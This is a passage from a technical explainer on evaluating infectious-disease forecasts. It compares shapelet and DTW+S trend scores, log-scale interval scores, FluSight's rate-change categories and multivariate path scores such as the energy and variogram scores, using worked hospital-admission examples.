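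The scores also depend on the flatness scale, θ, which was 40 in the running example. A state that had once seen admissions change by 400 a week might use a θ of 400, and the same wave would then look fairly flat. Flat's score would rise from −0.38 to 0.80 and Overshoot's would fall from 1.00 to 0.62, putting Flat back ahead, which is the ranking the method was meant to overturn. Srivastava and colleagues report that other reasonable settings didn't affect their conclusions about the two ensembles. Those conclusions rest on averages over many states, though, and the score for a single forecast can depend heavily on the choice.

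Smoothing makes the observed curve easier to classify but also flattens its peaks. A one-week peak of 300 between two weeks of 150 becomes 200 in a three-week average. The forecasts were not smoothed, so an exact prediction of the sharp peak would be compared with a flatter one.

The score ignores size by design, but it does so to a greater extent than the flat-versus-surge argument requires. A forecast of 20, 50, 90 and 140 admissions is exactly 100 below the observed wave every week, so it has the same steps and gets a perfect score. But the last observed count was 100, so this forecast has admissions falling from 100 to 20 before they recover. The score leaves out that fall because it covers only the four predicted weeks. Adding the last observed value to both curves would fix this, but it would require a fourth independent shapelet.

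### DTW+S: shapes that come early or late

Four weeks is too short to contain a whole wave. In longer projections, a model may also predict the right wave at the wrong time. Suppose weekly admissions are 100, 100, 200, 400, 200, 100, 100, 100 and a model predicts the same peak one week late. Its MAE is 75, because it is too low on the way up and too high on the way down. A flat forecast of 100 scores better, with an MAE of 62.5.

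Srivastava extended the method to such cases with DTW+S, which combines shapelets with dynamic time warping, an established technique for matching two series that run at different speeds. The method slides a four-week window along each curve and calculates the shapelet representation at every position. A 26-week curve becomes a table with 23 columns, each describing the trend in one window. Time warping then pairs the columns of one table with those of the other to minimize the sum of the squared distances between paired columns. The pairing must keep the columns in order, include every column, and match first with first and last with last.

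In the example, each curve has five columns. Columns 2 to 5 of the late forecast are identical to columns 1 to 4 of the observed curve, so when these are matched, only the two ends contribute to the distance.

The local windows also help when a model misjudges several peaks by different amounts. If it predicts a large wave and then a small one, but the small one comes first, rescaling the whole forecast by a single factor won't make the curves match. Compared window by window, both curves still rise, peak, fall and rise again. Srivastava gives such an example, in which a straight line has a lower MAE than a model with the right sequence of trends, and notes that neither rescaling nor ordinary time warping solves the problem.

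Someone has to set a limit on the time shift the score allows. Srivastava suggests five weeks for epidemics, since peaks four or five weeks apart in two models may refer to the same event, while peaks further apart may come from different variants. The score does not penalize shifts within the limit, except at the ends of the curve, so a hospital that needs to know the week of the peak would still have to score the peak's date separately.

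The follow-up papers mostly use a shorter list of shapelets: increase, surge, flat and a symmetric peak of 1, 2, 2, 1. The peak fills one of the gaps in the original list. With these four shapes, the cosine score for the forecast of a trough in place of a peak would be −0.06 instead of 0.61, but the score for Zigzag would still be 0.97. However, DTW+S normally uses ordinary distance instead of the cosine, which separates Zigzag a little better. A four-week forecast has a single column, so there is nothing to align. Before squaring, the distances from the observed wave are 0.09 for Parallel, 0.25 for Overshoot, 0.38 for Zigzag and 2.20 for Flat.

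Srivastava tested the measure on 64 datasets from a public archive of time-series classification problems, giving each test series the class of its nearest neighbour. DTW+S made fewer errors than ordinary time warping on 57.7% of the datasets. Without the flat shapelet, that share fell to 39.1%, because small random wobbles then counted as real patterns. Even with the flat shapelet, DTW+S misclassified 35% of the series in one noisy dataset, compared with 0.4% for ordinary time warping, but smoothing the data first cut the DTW+S error to 0.2%. On another dataset, where the classes differed more in scale than in shape, DTW+S had an error of 23%, compared with 7% for ordinary time warping. These results support using the flat shapelet and smoothing the data first, but they come from general classification problems and provide little evidence about scoring epidemic forecasts.

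### Averaging curves without losing the peak

In the version presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, *Aligning Time-series by Local Trends* (Srivastava, 2025) applies the method to ensembles. It aligns many curves with DTW+S, then averages the timing and height of the matched points. If one model predicts a peak of 200 in week 5 and another a peak of 400 in week 9, the aligned average has a peak of 300 in week 7. The usual week-by-week average would have two lower humps or one broad one.

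The test used 12 sets of simulated curves. One contained 75 influenza projections from a single model. Six had 1,000 curves each from ten influenza models, and five had about 1,100 each from 11 models of RSV. Srivastava compared each ensemble's peak with the average height and average date of the individual curves' peaks.

| | Error in peak height, influenza | Error in peak height, RSV | Size of timing error, all sets |
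|---|---|---|---|
| Week-by-week mean | 28% to 38% too low | 11% to 12% too low | 8% to 15% |
| DTW+S average | 1% to 3% too low | 2% too low | 1% to 8% |

Time warping without shapelets did well on peak height in the single-model set, but in the other sets it mostly flattened the peak about as much as the plain mean did. The results are clear, but the benchmark suits DTW+S, which by construction does something close to averaging aligned peaks. The DTW+S average also assumes that all the curves pass through a similar sequence of shapes. If half the models predict one wave and half predict two, there is no natural way to match their curves.

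Srivastava states that the work is "not about forecasting". The curves are scenario projections, so the test checks whether the ensemble represents the models faithfully, not whether the models were right. Several scenario modelling hubs, which collect such projections for policymakers, were considering the approach.

Other groups have used parts of the idea. *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems* uses the "surge" shapelet to decide when an outbreak was under way. It marks a week as part of an upward trend if the correlation between the surrounding weeks and the shapelet passes a threshold. Evaluators can then check whether a warning system issued its warning at the right time.

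Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, address the flattened peak without shapelets. They shift each curve in time as a whole, whereas DTW+S can shift different parts by different amounts. They also require the combined curve to obey part of a standard transmission model, in which people become infectious at one rate and recover or die at another. The combined curve therefore describes a possible epidemic, with rates that an epidemiologist can interpret, whereas an average of aligned points may not. A setting moves the method from a mean towards a median, which reduces the influence of any one extreme curve. In simulations based on early estimates for COVID-19, the combined curve had a single peak, while the week-by-week mean and median had lower peaks or several. As with the DTW+S average, this test compares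 a summary with the curves that went into it, not with an epidemic that followed.

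## Scoring growth and direction, 2022 to 2026

Shapelets rank Overshoot above Flat, but the score works only on point forecasts and can reward a forecaster for reporting something she doesn't believe. A simpler method is to take the logarithm of every predicted and observed count, then calculate WIS as usual. This gives the same ranking, works with the quantile forecasts that hubs already collect, and remains proper. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that this method amounts to scoring the epidemic's growth rate. CDC has also asked influenza forecasters directly for the direction and size of the change in admissions.

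### From log counts to growth rates

Let y₀ be the last observed count and r the epidemic's average growth rate per week over the next t weeks. The count in week t is then

yₜ = y₀ × exp(r × t)

Any forecast above zero can be written the same way, as xₜ = y₀ × exp(f × t), where f is the average growth rate it implies. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes y₀:

|ln xₜ − ln yₜ| = |(ln y₀ + f × t) − (ln y₀ + r × t)| = t × |f − r|

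The absolute error of the log count is therefore the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the number of weeks. By week 4 of the running example, admissions have risen from 100 to 240, so the average growth rate r is ln(2.4)/4 = 0.2189, or about 24% growth a week. Overshoot's forecast of 500 implies a rate of ln(5)/4 = 0.4024. The rates differ by 0.1835, and multiplying that by four weeks gives 0.734, which equals the absolute error of the log count, ln(500/240).

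Scores on ordinary counts penalize overestimating the growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. The Overshoot forecast's growth rate was too high by 0.1835, and it missed week 4 admissions by 260. A forecast whose growth rate was too low by 0.1835 would have predicted about 115 admissions, missing by 125. On the log scale, both absolute errors are 0.734.

The factor t means that an error in the growth rate produces four times as much log error four weeks ahead as one week ahead. The result assumes the forecaster started from the right count. If the first release contains only 75% of the admissions in the final data, a team that starts from that number and predicts the growth rate perfectly will still have a log error of 0.29 at every horizon.

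The log score is the logarithm of a probability and is unrelated to the log scale. Bosse and colleagues point out that the difference between two forecasts' log scores stays the same when an evaluator transforms the counts, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the comparison.

### Relative errors and equal weights

The log error also approximates a relative error, because ln(x/y) is close to x/y − 1 when the forecast x is near the outcome y. The symmetric percentage error is the closest match among the common percentage errors. If a forecast is off by a factor of three, the log error is 1.10 and the symmetric error is 1.00. Unlike the symmetric error, the log error has no upper limit. WIS on log counts is therefore roughly a symmetric percentage error for forecasts with intervals.

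A third reading concerns how much weight each place and week gets in an average. If the truth follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and a forecaster reports exactly that curve, her expected CRPS is

σ/√π

Even a perfect forecaster gets worse scores where counts vary more, which is usually where they are larger. Suppose the standard deviation is always 20% of the mean. A state with a mean of 50 admissions has a standard deviation of 10 and an expected CRPS of 5.6, while a state with a mean of 5,000 has an expected CRPS of 564. On the log scale, the standard deviation is about 0.2 in both states and the expected CRPS is about 0.11.

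The logarithm equalizes scores in this way if the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. If the variance does instead, as with purely random counts, the square root is the right transformation. To see which case applied to forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub, Bosse and colleagues modelled the ensemble's WIS as a power of its median forecast. A power of 1 would favour the logarithm and a power of 0.5 the square root. The estimates were between 0.83 and 0.89, so the logarithm fits better, though it overcorrects slightly and gives small counts somewhat higher scores. Between case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000, the expected score differed by a factor of about two on the log scale and more than ten on the square-root scale.

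Bracher and colleagues wanted places with many deaths to count for more, because planners need to know the burden. Bosse and colleagues reply that a score based on counts gives little weight to predicting an upswing while numbers are low, when some officials most want a warning. They recommend reporting scores on both scales, and suggest that a hub could also add the two scores, using weights its users choose.

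### Zeros, and the order of the steps

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so evaluators usually add a small number a to every count and score ln(x + a). If a = 1 and no cases occur, a forecast of one case has an error of ln(2) = 0.69, and a forecast of 1,000 has an error of 6.9. Both forecasts would have the same symmetric percentage error.

The added number, a, affects the results when counts are small. Bosse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that it makes little difference for counts above 5a and almost none above 50a. A larger a gives small places less weight, and a very large one gives nearly the same weighting as ordinary counts. In the European data, an a of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight.

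A related problem is that intervals that reach zero become very wide on the log scale. With a = 1, an interval from 0 to 200 cases has a width of 5.3, while one from 20 to 200 has a width of 2.3. Raising a to 10 reduces the first width to 3.0. Some of the 50% intervals from the European hub's baseline for German cases in July 2021 included zero, so the baseline received very large penalties for dispersion.

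Taking logs before scoring keeps WIS proper, because it only redefines the quantity that teams predict. Logs also preserve order, so the logarithm of a team's 90% quantile is the 90% quantile of the log count. A hub can therefore rescore old forecasts without asking teams for new submissions.

Taking logs after scoring makes the score improper. Suppose next week will bring either 100 or 200 admissions, with equal chances. Forecasts of 150 and 101 both have an expected absolute error of 50. If the evaluator takes the log of each error, the forecast of 150 always scores ln(50) = 3.91, while 101 scores either ln(1) = 0 or ln(99) = 4.60, an average of 2.30. The log therefore favors a forecast that might be almost exactly right, even at the risk of a larger error. When Bosse and colleagues took logs of the CRPS in a simulation, forecasters did best by reporting a spread of 0.9 when the true spread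 was 1.

CDC scored its 2023–24 influenza forecasts on log counts, citing this work, to reduce the effect of differences in state size. It also reports comparing the geometric mean of each model's WIS with the baseline's. Taken literally, this means taking a second logarithm, this time of the scores, because a geometric mean is the exponential of an average logarithm. That would slightly favour overconfident models. The phrase may instead refer to the geometric mean of pairwise score ratios used to calculate relative WIS. Bosse and colleagues note that dividing by a baseline's score isn't strictly proper either, but they regard it as established practice and largely harmless.

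### Missed upswings and missed downturns

Bosse and colleagues used a = 1 to rescore European forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from March 2021 to December 2022. They compared seven models that had covered 32 countries on at least 46 dates, and reported mainly on forecasts made two weeks ahead. They left out about 13% of the observations as data anomalies.

When forecasts for Germany were scored on ordinary counts, the hub ensemble received some of its worst scores around the peak of May 2022, when it predicted increases while cases were already falling. It also missed the upswing of July 2021, but this had little effect on its scores because case numbers were still low. Scoring on the log scale penalized the missed upswing more and the missed downturn less.

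If cases double from 1,000 to 2,000 and a team predicted no change, its forecast misses by 1,000. If cases halve from 100,000 to 50,000 and the team again predicted no change, its forecast misses by 50,000. An average of absolute errors gives the second error 50 times the weight of the first, but both have a log error of 0.69.

For a single forecast target, the two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the rankings differed considerably once Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over countries and dates. The scales also agreed less at longer horizons. The ensemble ranked first on both. The ILM-EKF model moved up for cases because the log scale penalized its overestimates less, and the baseline moved down because of its wide intervals near zero. If a hub uses such a baseline as its reference, switching to the log scale will improve the other models' relative scores.

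The test doesn't show which ranking is more useful to officials. Bosse and colleagues made no assumptions about what policymakers prefer.

### The four forecasts on the log scale

The table gives the log error of each forecast in the running example. The last column instead gives the average error in week-to-week growth, starting from the last observed value.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Mean log error | Mean error in week-to-week growth |
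|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Overshoot | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Parallel | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Zigzag | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Overshoot now narrowly beats Flat on mean log error, and the WIS ranking changes in the same way. For week 4, using the two intervals from the section on WIS, Flat scores 0.56 and Overshoot 0.43 on the log scale, compared with 94.5 and 150 on ordinary counts. Overshoot's 95% interval, from 250 to 1,000, is five times as wide as Flat's in admissions, but the two are equally wide on the log scale because each interval's upper limit is four times its lower limit. Over all four weeks, the average log WIS is 0.30 for Flat, 0.27 for Overshoot and 0.095 for each of the other two forecasts.

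The barely rising forecast of 96, 100, 106 and 115 ties with Overshoot, so, as with symmetric percentage error, Overshoot's lead doesn't come from having predicted a surge. That forecast implies growth of less than 4% a week and Overshoot implies about 50%, with the true rate halfway between them on the log scale.

Parallel and Zigzag get exactly the same score. Zigzag predicts a fall from 144 admissions in week 1 to 125 in week 2, but 125 is still above the 100 last observed, so it counts as average growth of about 12% a week under the log score. The true average was 22%. Parallel predicted 34%, which is just as far from 22% on the log scale. The transformation scores the average growth up to each week separately, so the fall between weeks 1 and 2 is not scored.

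Bosse and colleagues mention two ways to get closer to scoring the trend. One is to divide every forecast and outcome by the last observed count, which scores multiplicative growth. In the example, this divides every value by 100, so the ranking would be the same as under MAE.

The other is to score growth from each week to the next, ln xₜ − ln xₜ₋₁, which they liken to comparing the shapes of the two curves. The last column of the table scores the point forecasts this way. Parallel misses only the first step and then matches the true growth exactly. Zigzag comes last because it gets the direction of two steps wrong and greatly exaggerates a third. The measure is sensitive to noise, since one misreported count distorts growth both into and out of that week.

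Hubs can't apply this to quantile forecasts, because the quantiles for each week don't determine the quantiles of the growth between weeks. Suppose a team thinks admissions are equally likely to go from 100 to 200, from 200 to 100, or from 300 to 600. The median is 200 in both weeks, but the median growth is a doubling. To score growth, evaluators need teams to submit simulated paths or quantiles for growth itself.

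### FluSight's rate-change target

CDC asked teams for the probability of each of five categories of change: large decrease, decrease, stable, increase and large increase. It requested these forecasts only for the two-week horizon in 2022–23 and for every horizon from 2023–24, according to release notes on R-universe, a site that distributes statistical software.

Under CDC's rules for 2025–26, the category depends on the weekly admission rate per 100,000 people in the target week minus the rate in the week before the forecast week. That earlier week is usually the latest for which CDC has published data. CDC set separate thresholds for each horizon, based on past changes, and applies the same ones to every state. A threshold of 1 per 100,000 means 10 admissions in a state of one million people and 100 in a state of ten million. Any change of fewer than 10 admissions counts as stable, even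 if admissions more than triple from 4 to 13.

The target therefore measures the change in burden, not the growth rate. In the same state, a rise from 20 to 160 admissions falls in the same category as a rise from 200 to 340, although the first is a 700% increase and the second a 70% increase.

Teams can answer the question with their existing models. Signature Science's *Forecasting Influenza in Support of Public Health Decision Making* (2024), a software package for FluSight forecasters, fits a distribution to a team's quantiles for the target week and uses it to calculate the probability of each category. This works because every change is measured from the same published week, whose count the software treats as known. That assumption isn't quite safe, because CDC judges the forecasts on finalized data. If late reports raise the starting count by 15, the change falls by 15, even if the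 forecast for the target week was perfect.

Suppose the state in the running example has five million people. Under thresholds invented for illustration, a change counts as stable if it is below 15, 20, 35 and 50 admissions in weeks 1 to 4 respectively, and as large if it is at least 40, 70, 100 and 125.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | +20, increase | +50, increase | +90, increase | +140, large increase |
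| Flat | 0, stable | 0, stable | 0, stable | 0, stable |
| Overshoot | +50, large increase | +125, large increase | +240, large increase | +400, large increase |
| Parallel | +44, large increase | +80, large increase | +128, large increase | +188, large increase |
| Zigzag | +44, large increase | +25, increase | +128, large increase | +100, increase |

Flat's category is never correct, and each of the others is correct once. Zigzag is in an increasing category every week, although its curve falls twice.

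### Three scores for ordered categories

CDC's main page of rules for 2025–26 doesn't name a score for these forecasts. The log score from the earlier influenza challenges would work, and so would two others that are also proper. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the five probabilities,

Brier = (p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p₅ − o₅)²

where oₖ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the rest. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The ranked probability score (RPS) does the same with cumulative probabilities,

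RPS = (P₁ − O₁)² + … + (P₄ − O₄)²

where Pₖ is the probability of category k or any lower one, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome was in category k or lower and 0 otherwise. It runs from 0 to 4 here, though some evaluators divide it by the number of terms. The RPS is the CRPS applied to categories, with the boundaries between them as its thresholds.

Suppose a large increase occurs. Three teams had each given it a probability of 0.4 and divided the remaining 0.6 differently.

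| | Large decrease | Decrease | Stable | Increase | Large increase | Log score | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Team B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Team C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The log score depends only on the 0.4, so the teams tie. The Brier score also ignores the order of the categories, so it gives the same score to A, which expected some kind of increase, and B, which thought a decrease the most likely outcome. It ranks C first because squaring penalizes a single wrong probability of 0.5 more than several small ones. Only the RPS gives A the best score, because A put most of its remaining probability next to the right answer. The RPS is therefore the natural choice for a target whose categories run from large decrease to large increase.

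When a team is certain of one category, its RPS is the number of categories by which it was wrong. If the four teams in the running example were all certain, the average RPS would be 1.25 for Flat and 0.75 for each of the others. Overshoot would score better than Flat because it predicted the surge, but it would tie with Parallel and Zigzag. The average Brier score would be 2 for Flat and 1.5 for each of the others. The log score would need a floor, because every team gave zero probability to something that happened.

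### What the categories lose

A difference of one admission can change a forecast's score a great deal. Suppose a team gives 0.7 to an increase and 0.3 to a large increase in week 4, and the boundary between the two, invented for this example, is a rise of 125. If admissions rise by 124, the forecast's RPS is 0.09. If they rise by 125, it is 0.49, the log score falls from −0.36 to −1.20, and the Brier score worsens from 0.18 to 0.98. A revision to the data after the forecast could make the same difference. Within a category, the size of the change doesn't affect the score, so rises of 125 and 400 are scored the same.

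Comparing two dates also leaves out what happens between them. If admissions went from 100 to 200, 260, 180 and back to 100, the four-week change would be zero and the right answer would be "stable", although a complete wave had passed. The forecasts for the other three horizons would show admissions above the starting level. But they compare each week with the same starting week, so a fall from one week to the next appears only if it changes the category. Teams also give separate probabilities for each horizon, so they can't state the probability of a rise followed by a fall.

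The target is harder to predict in some seasons than in others. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* derived thresholds for weekly changes from an older CDC surveillance network and applied them to the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. Both seasons had a similar number of stable weeks, but 2022–23 had more large increases and decreases. A team that submitted the same long-run frequencies every week would probably have scored worse in 2022–23, so an average RPS needs a reference forecast from the same season, as WIS does.

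CDC's main evaluations give little idea of how well teams did on this target. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* measures skill with WIS, relative WIS and coverage, and CDC's report on 2023–24 gives no scores for the categories. The target is also optional. Ray and colleagues did not submit category forecasts from Flusion, the model with the best admissions forecasts in 2023–24, so a ranking on direction for that season would leave it out.

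The same scores work for other ordered categories. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* gives the example of teams predicting whether weekly admissions will be low, moderate, high or very high. Those categories describe the level of an epidemic, so a team can predict the right one without knowing whether admissions are rising or falling.

### Giving rising weeks more weight

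Another approach keeps the ordinary error and changes how much each week counts. Craddock, Wertheim and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions using Lasso Vector Autoregression*, argue that health departments most need accurate forecasts while cases are rising. They weight each week's error by the rise in cases from the week before, after smoothing the data:

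slope-weighted MAE = Σ wₜ × |xₜ − yₜ| / Σ wₜ, where wₜ is the observed rise, or 0 if cases fell or stayed level

They used this measure, and a matching RMSE and bias, to compare three models that predict weekly mpox cases two weeks ahead in eight US states, counties and cities. The first predicts cases in each place from past cases in all eight. The second uses only that place's past cases, and the third repeats the average of its latest four weeks.

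| | All eight places | Own past only | Four-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope-weighted RMSE | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Slope-weighted MAE | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| Slope-weighted bias | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

The bias row is the most informative. All three methods predicted too few cases while cases were rising, but the model that used data from other places underpredicted by much less. It had a lower slope-weighted RMSE than the model using only local data in six of the eight places, and a higher one in Florida and Georgia. The evidence is modest, since it comes from 42 weeks of small counts, and Craddock and colleagues chose their four-week smoothing window because it gave the lowest errors in those same weeks.

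They interpret the scores as showing how well a model captured changes in incidence. But the formula uses only the slope of the observed curve, and the error is still the distance between the predicted and observed counts. In the running example, the weights are 20, 30, 40 and 50. The slope-weighted MAE is 89 for Flat, 156 for Overshoot, 38 for Parallel and 34 for Zigzag, which ranks the forecasts in the same order as ordinary MAE.

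Weighting by the observed rise also makes the score improper. Suppose last week had 100 cases, and a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of another 100, a 30% chance of 120 and a 10% chance of 200. Under ordinary MAE she should report the median, 100. Under the slope-weighted version, the three outcomes have weights of 0, 20 and 100. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0, 6 and 10. The last is more than half the total, so her best report is 200, even though she gives it only a 10% chance. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, except that weeks are weighted by their rise instead of selected. Bosse and colleagues likewise warn against scaling forecasts by the later observed value, but don't object to scaling by past observations, which forecasters already know.

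The weighted contextual interval score, an adaptation of WIS by Marshall, Parker and Gardner, gives up propriety for a different purpose. The user sets a threshold, the size of error that would make the forecast useless, and the score measures errors against it. A hospital that could cope with 50 unexpected patients might set the threshold at 50. Managers can interpret the result more easily than an average WIS, and can compare it between large and small places if each has a suitable threshold.

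In a simplified version for point forecasts, the penalty is the absolute error divided by 50, capped at 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of 100 admissions, a 30% chance of 200 and a 30% chance of 300. Reporting her median, 200, gives an expected penalty of 0.7. Reporting 100 gives 0.6, because a miss of 200 gets the same penalty as a miss of 50. She therefore does best by reporting the most likely outcome, even though she thinks admissions will probably be at least twice as high. The paper that introduced the score acknowledges that it is improper, recommends it for reviewing past forecasts and advises against using it to rank competing teams.

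## Scoring the whole path: dependence between weeks

Weekly quantiles don't show how a forecast links one week to the next. These links also don't affect the log score, coverage or WIS when a hub calculates them week by week, because the scores then depend only on each week's separate distribution.

### Two weeks with the same odds

Let Fₜ be a team's predictive distribution for week t alone, and yₜ the outcome. Over T weeks, a week-by-week score has the form

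(1/T) × Σ S(Fₜ, yₜ)

where S is the score for one week. The log score, coverage and WIS all calculate S from Fₜ and yₜ alone. As with the errors of single-number forecasts, no term contains two weeks at once, so if two forecasts have the same distribution for every week, they get the same score whatever happens. Taking logs of the counts or giving some weeks more weight doesn't change this.

Suppose two teams forecast hospital admissions for the next two weeks, and both give 50 and 150 admissions an equal chance in each week. In forecast A, both weeks have the same value, so the curve is flat at either 50 or 150. In forecast B, the weeks have different values, so admissions either rise from 50 to 150 or fall from 150 to 50. Whichever values occur, both forecasts have a log score of ln(0.5) = −0.69 and a CRPS of 25 in each week. All their prediction intervals run from 50 to 150 and contain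 the outcome.

For a hospital that can handle 100 admissions a week, the chance that the peak exceeds capacity is 50% under forecast A and 100% under forecast B.

A and B are the extremes of a range. If the two weeks match with probability r, the peak exceeds 100 with probability 1 − r/2, and every r from 0 to 1 gives the same weekly distributions. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that weekly distributions can't determine the probability of an event that depends on the path. A forecaster can compute weekly quantiles directly from simulated paths, but must assume how the weeks are linked to build paths from quantiles. Weekly quantiles are enough for a manager who only needs to know about one week.

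The same problem affects prediction intervals, because coverage in each week doesn't determine how often the whole curve stays inside them. Suppose a team's 95% intervals contain the observed value exactly 95% of the time in each of four weeks. The chance that all four values fall inside is 95% if the misses always happen together, 81% if the weeks are independent, and 80% if the misses never coincide.

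### Why weekly bands hide the peak

Modellers often simulate hundreds of epidemic curves and then summarize them one day at a time, for example by shading the area between each day's 25th and 75th percentiles. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues showed that such summaries tend to hide the peaks (*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, *Nature Physics*, 2021).

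They illustrate this with an invented island of one million people, where epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Every simulated curve has the same shape and peaks at more than 4,000 infections, but the dates differ. On any given day most curves are far from their peak, so the daily percentiles suggest a peak of only 2,000 to 3,000.

Real simulations had the same problem. The researchers examined 500 curves of daily hospital admissions in Denmark from May to October 2020, simulated on the assumption that people would stop social distancing. Of these curves, 67% peaked above the 75th percentile for that day. The figure was 54% under moderate assumptions about distancing and 38% under the most favourable ones.

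The percentiles could still be correct despite these figures. On any one day, a quarter of the curves should be above the 75th percentile. But each curve was checked on its own highest day, when it was especially likely to be in that quarter, so it's a mistake to read the top of the band as a limit on the peak.

Juul and colleagues propose ranking whole curves instead. Their method repeatedly draws a random group of curves, such as 50 of the 500, and finds the area the group spans. A curve gets a point each time it lies entirely within that area. After many draws, the curves with the most points are the most central, and the summary shows the area spanned by the top half. Because that area contains whole curves, it contains their peaks. A variant gives partial credit for each day that a curve lies inside the area, with less credit for later days. Juul and colleagues say the best ranking method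 is still an open question.

They also suggest counting how many curves contain a given event. If half the curves have at least 300 admissions a day for 20 days in a row, the estimated probability of that event is 50%. Neither summary is a score, because neither compares the forecast with what happened. But once the outcome is known, an evaluator can score the event's probability with the squared penalty from the first section. If the peak exceeds 100 in the two-week example, the penalty is 0.25 for A and 0 for B.

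### The energy score and the variogram score

The energy score extends the CRPS from one week to a whole path. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast, each a complete path, and let y be the observed path. Then

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ × E‖X − X′‖

where E is the average over the forecast's possible paths and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over all weeks. The first term is the average distance from the forecast's paths to the outcome. The second gives credit for the spread among those paths, without which a team would do best to hide its uncertainty. Lower is better, and with a single week the energy score is the CRPS. It is also strictly proper, so only a team's true beliefs give the best expected score.

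Suppose admissions turn out to be 50 and then 150. Both of A's paths are 100 away from this outcome. The two paths are 141.4 apart, and two random draws differ half the time, so the average distance between draws is 70.7 and the second term is half that, 35.4. A's energy score is 100 − 35.4 = 64.6. One of B's paths is exactly right and the other is 141.4 away, for an average of 70.7. The second term is the same, so B's score is 70.7 − 35.4 = 35.4 (computed before rounding). Lower scores are better, so the energy score correctly ranks B ahead of A.

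Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score for weather forecasts in 2015. It compares the differences between pairs of weeks:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ × ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²

The sum is over pairs of weeks i and j, the weights wᵢⱼ are usually 1, and p is called the order. With p = 0.5, the observed difference of 100 becomes 10. Forecast A always has a difference of 0, so it scores (10 − 0)² = 100. Forecast B always has a difference of 100, so it scores 0. Some versions of the formula count each pair twice, which doubles the scores.

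A low order p makes the score more sensitive to small differences. If two weeks differ by 4 in the observed data and by 1 in the forecast, the penalty at p = 0.5 is 1. If they differ by 104 and 101, the penalty is only 0.02. At p = 2, the penalties are 225 and 378,225, so the largest differences dominate the score.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so some wrong forecasts can score as well as the right one. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, point out that the score can't detect a bias that is the same in every week, because subtracting one week's value from another's removes it.

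### Telling a rise from a fall

The variogram score also ignores direction, because it uses absolute differences. If admissions go from 50 to 150, a team that was certain of this rise scores 0, and so does a team that was certain of a fall from 150 to 50.

In that case the weekly scores would penalize the second team, which was wrong by 100 in both weeks. But they can't always distinguish two forecasts. Suppose one forecast gives equal chances to three sequences, 100 then 200, 200 then 300, and 300 then 100, so its chance of a rise is two in three. Another forecast reverses each sequence, so its chance of a fall is two in three. Both give 100, 200 and 300 equal chances in each week, and both have the same absolute differences between weeks. The two forecasts therefore tie on every weekly score and every variogram score, whatever happens.

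Scoring the signed week-to-week changes separates the two tied forecasts. If admissions go from 100 to 200, the change is +100. The first forecast gives equal chances to changes of +100, +100 and −200, and its CRPS for the change is 33. The second gives equal chances to changes of −100, −100 and +200, and its CRPS is 100.

The change alone says nothing about the level, so Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, keep the first week's value as well. They turn each path into

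D(x) = (x₁, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂, …)

and calculate the energy score from these numbers. This differenced energy score loses no information, because adding the changes back to the first value recovers the original path. It therefore remains strictly proper, but gives more weight to movement. In the rise-or-fall example, the second forecast's ordinary energy score is 45% higher than the first's, at 82 against 56. Its differenced score is 72% higher, at 116 against 67.

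PathFM is a model for general time series that produces whole paths. Yao and colleagues evaluate it with the energy, differenced energy and variogram scores, and with the CRPS of three numbers taken from each path: its total, its maximum and the first time it crosses a threshold. The table applies all six scores to the two-week example, where the outcome is 50 in the first week and 150 in the second, and the threshold is 100. The third forecast treats the two weeks as independent.

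| | A: weeks equal | B: weeks opposite | Weeks independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weekly CRPS | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Energy score | 64.6 | 35.4 | 42.7 |
| Differenced energy score | 95.7 | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| CRPS of the total | 50 | 0 | 12.5 |
| CRPS of the peak | 25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| CRPS of the first week above 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The last three rows are easier to explain to a health official than an energy score, because each measures something a hospital might ask about, but nothing else. A rising path and a falling path can have the same total and peak, so perfect scores on those two measures don't show that the forecast got the trend right.

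### The four forecasts as paths

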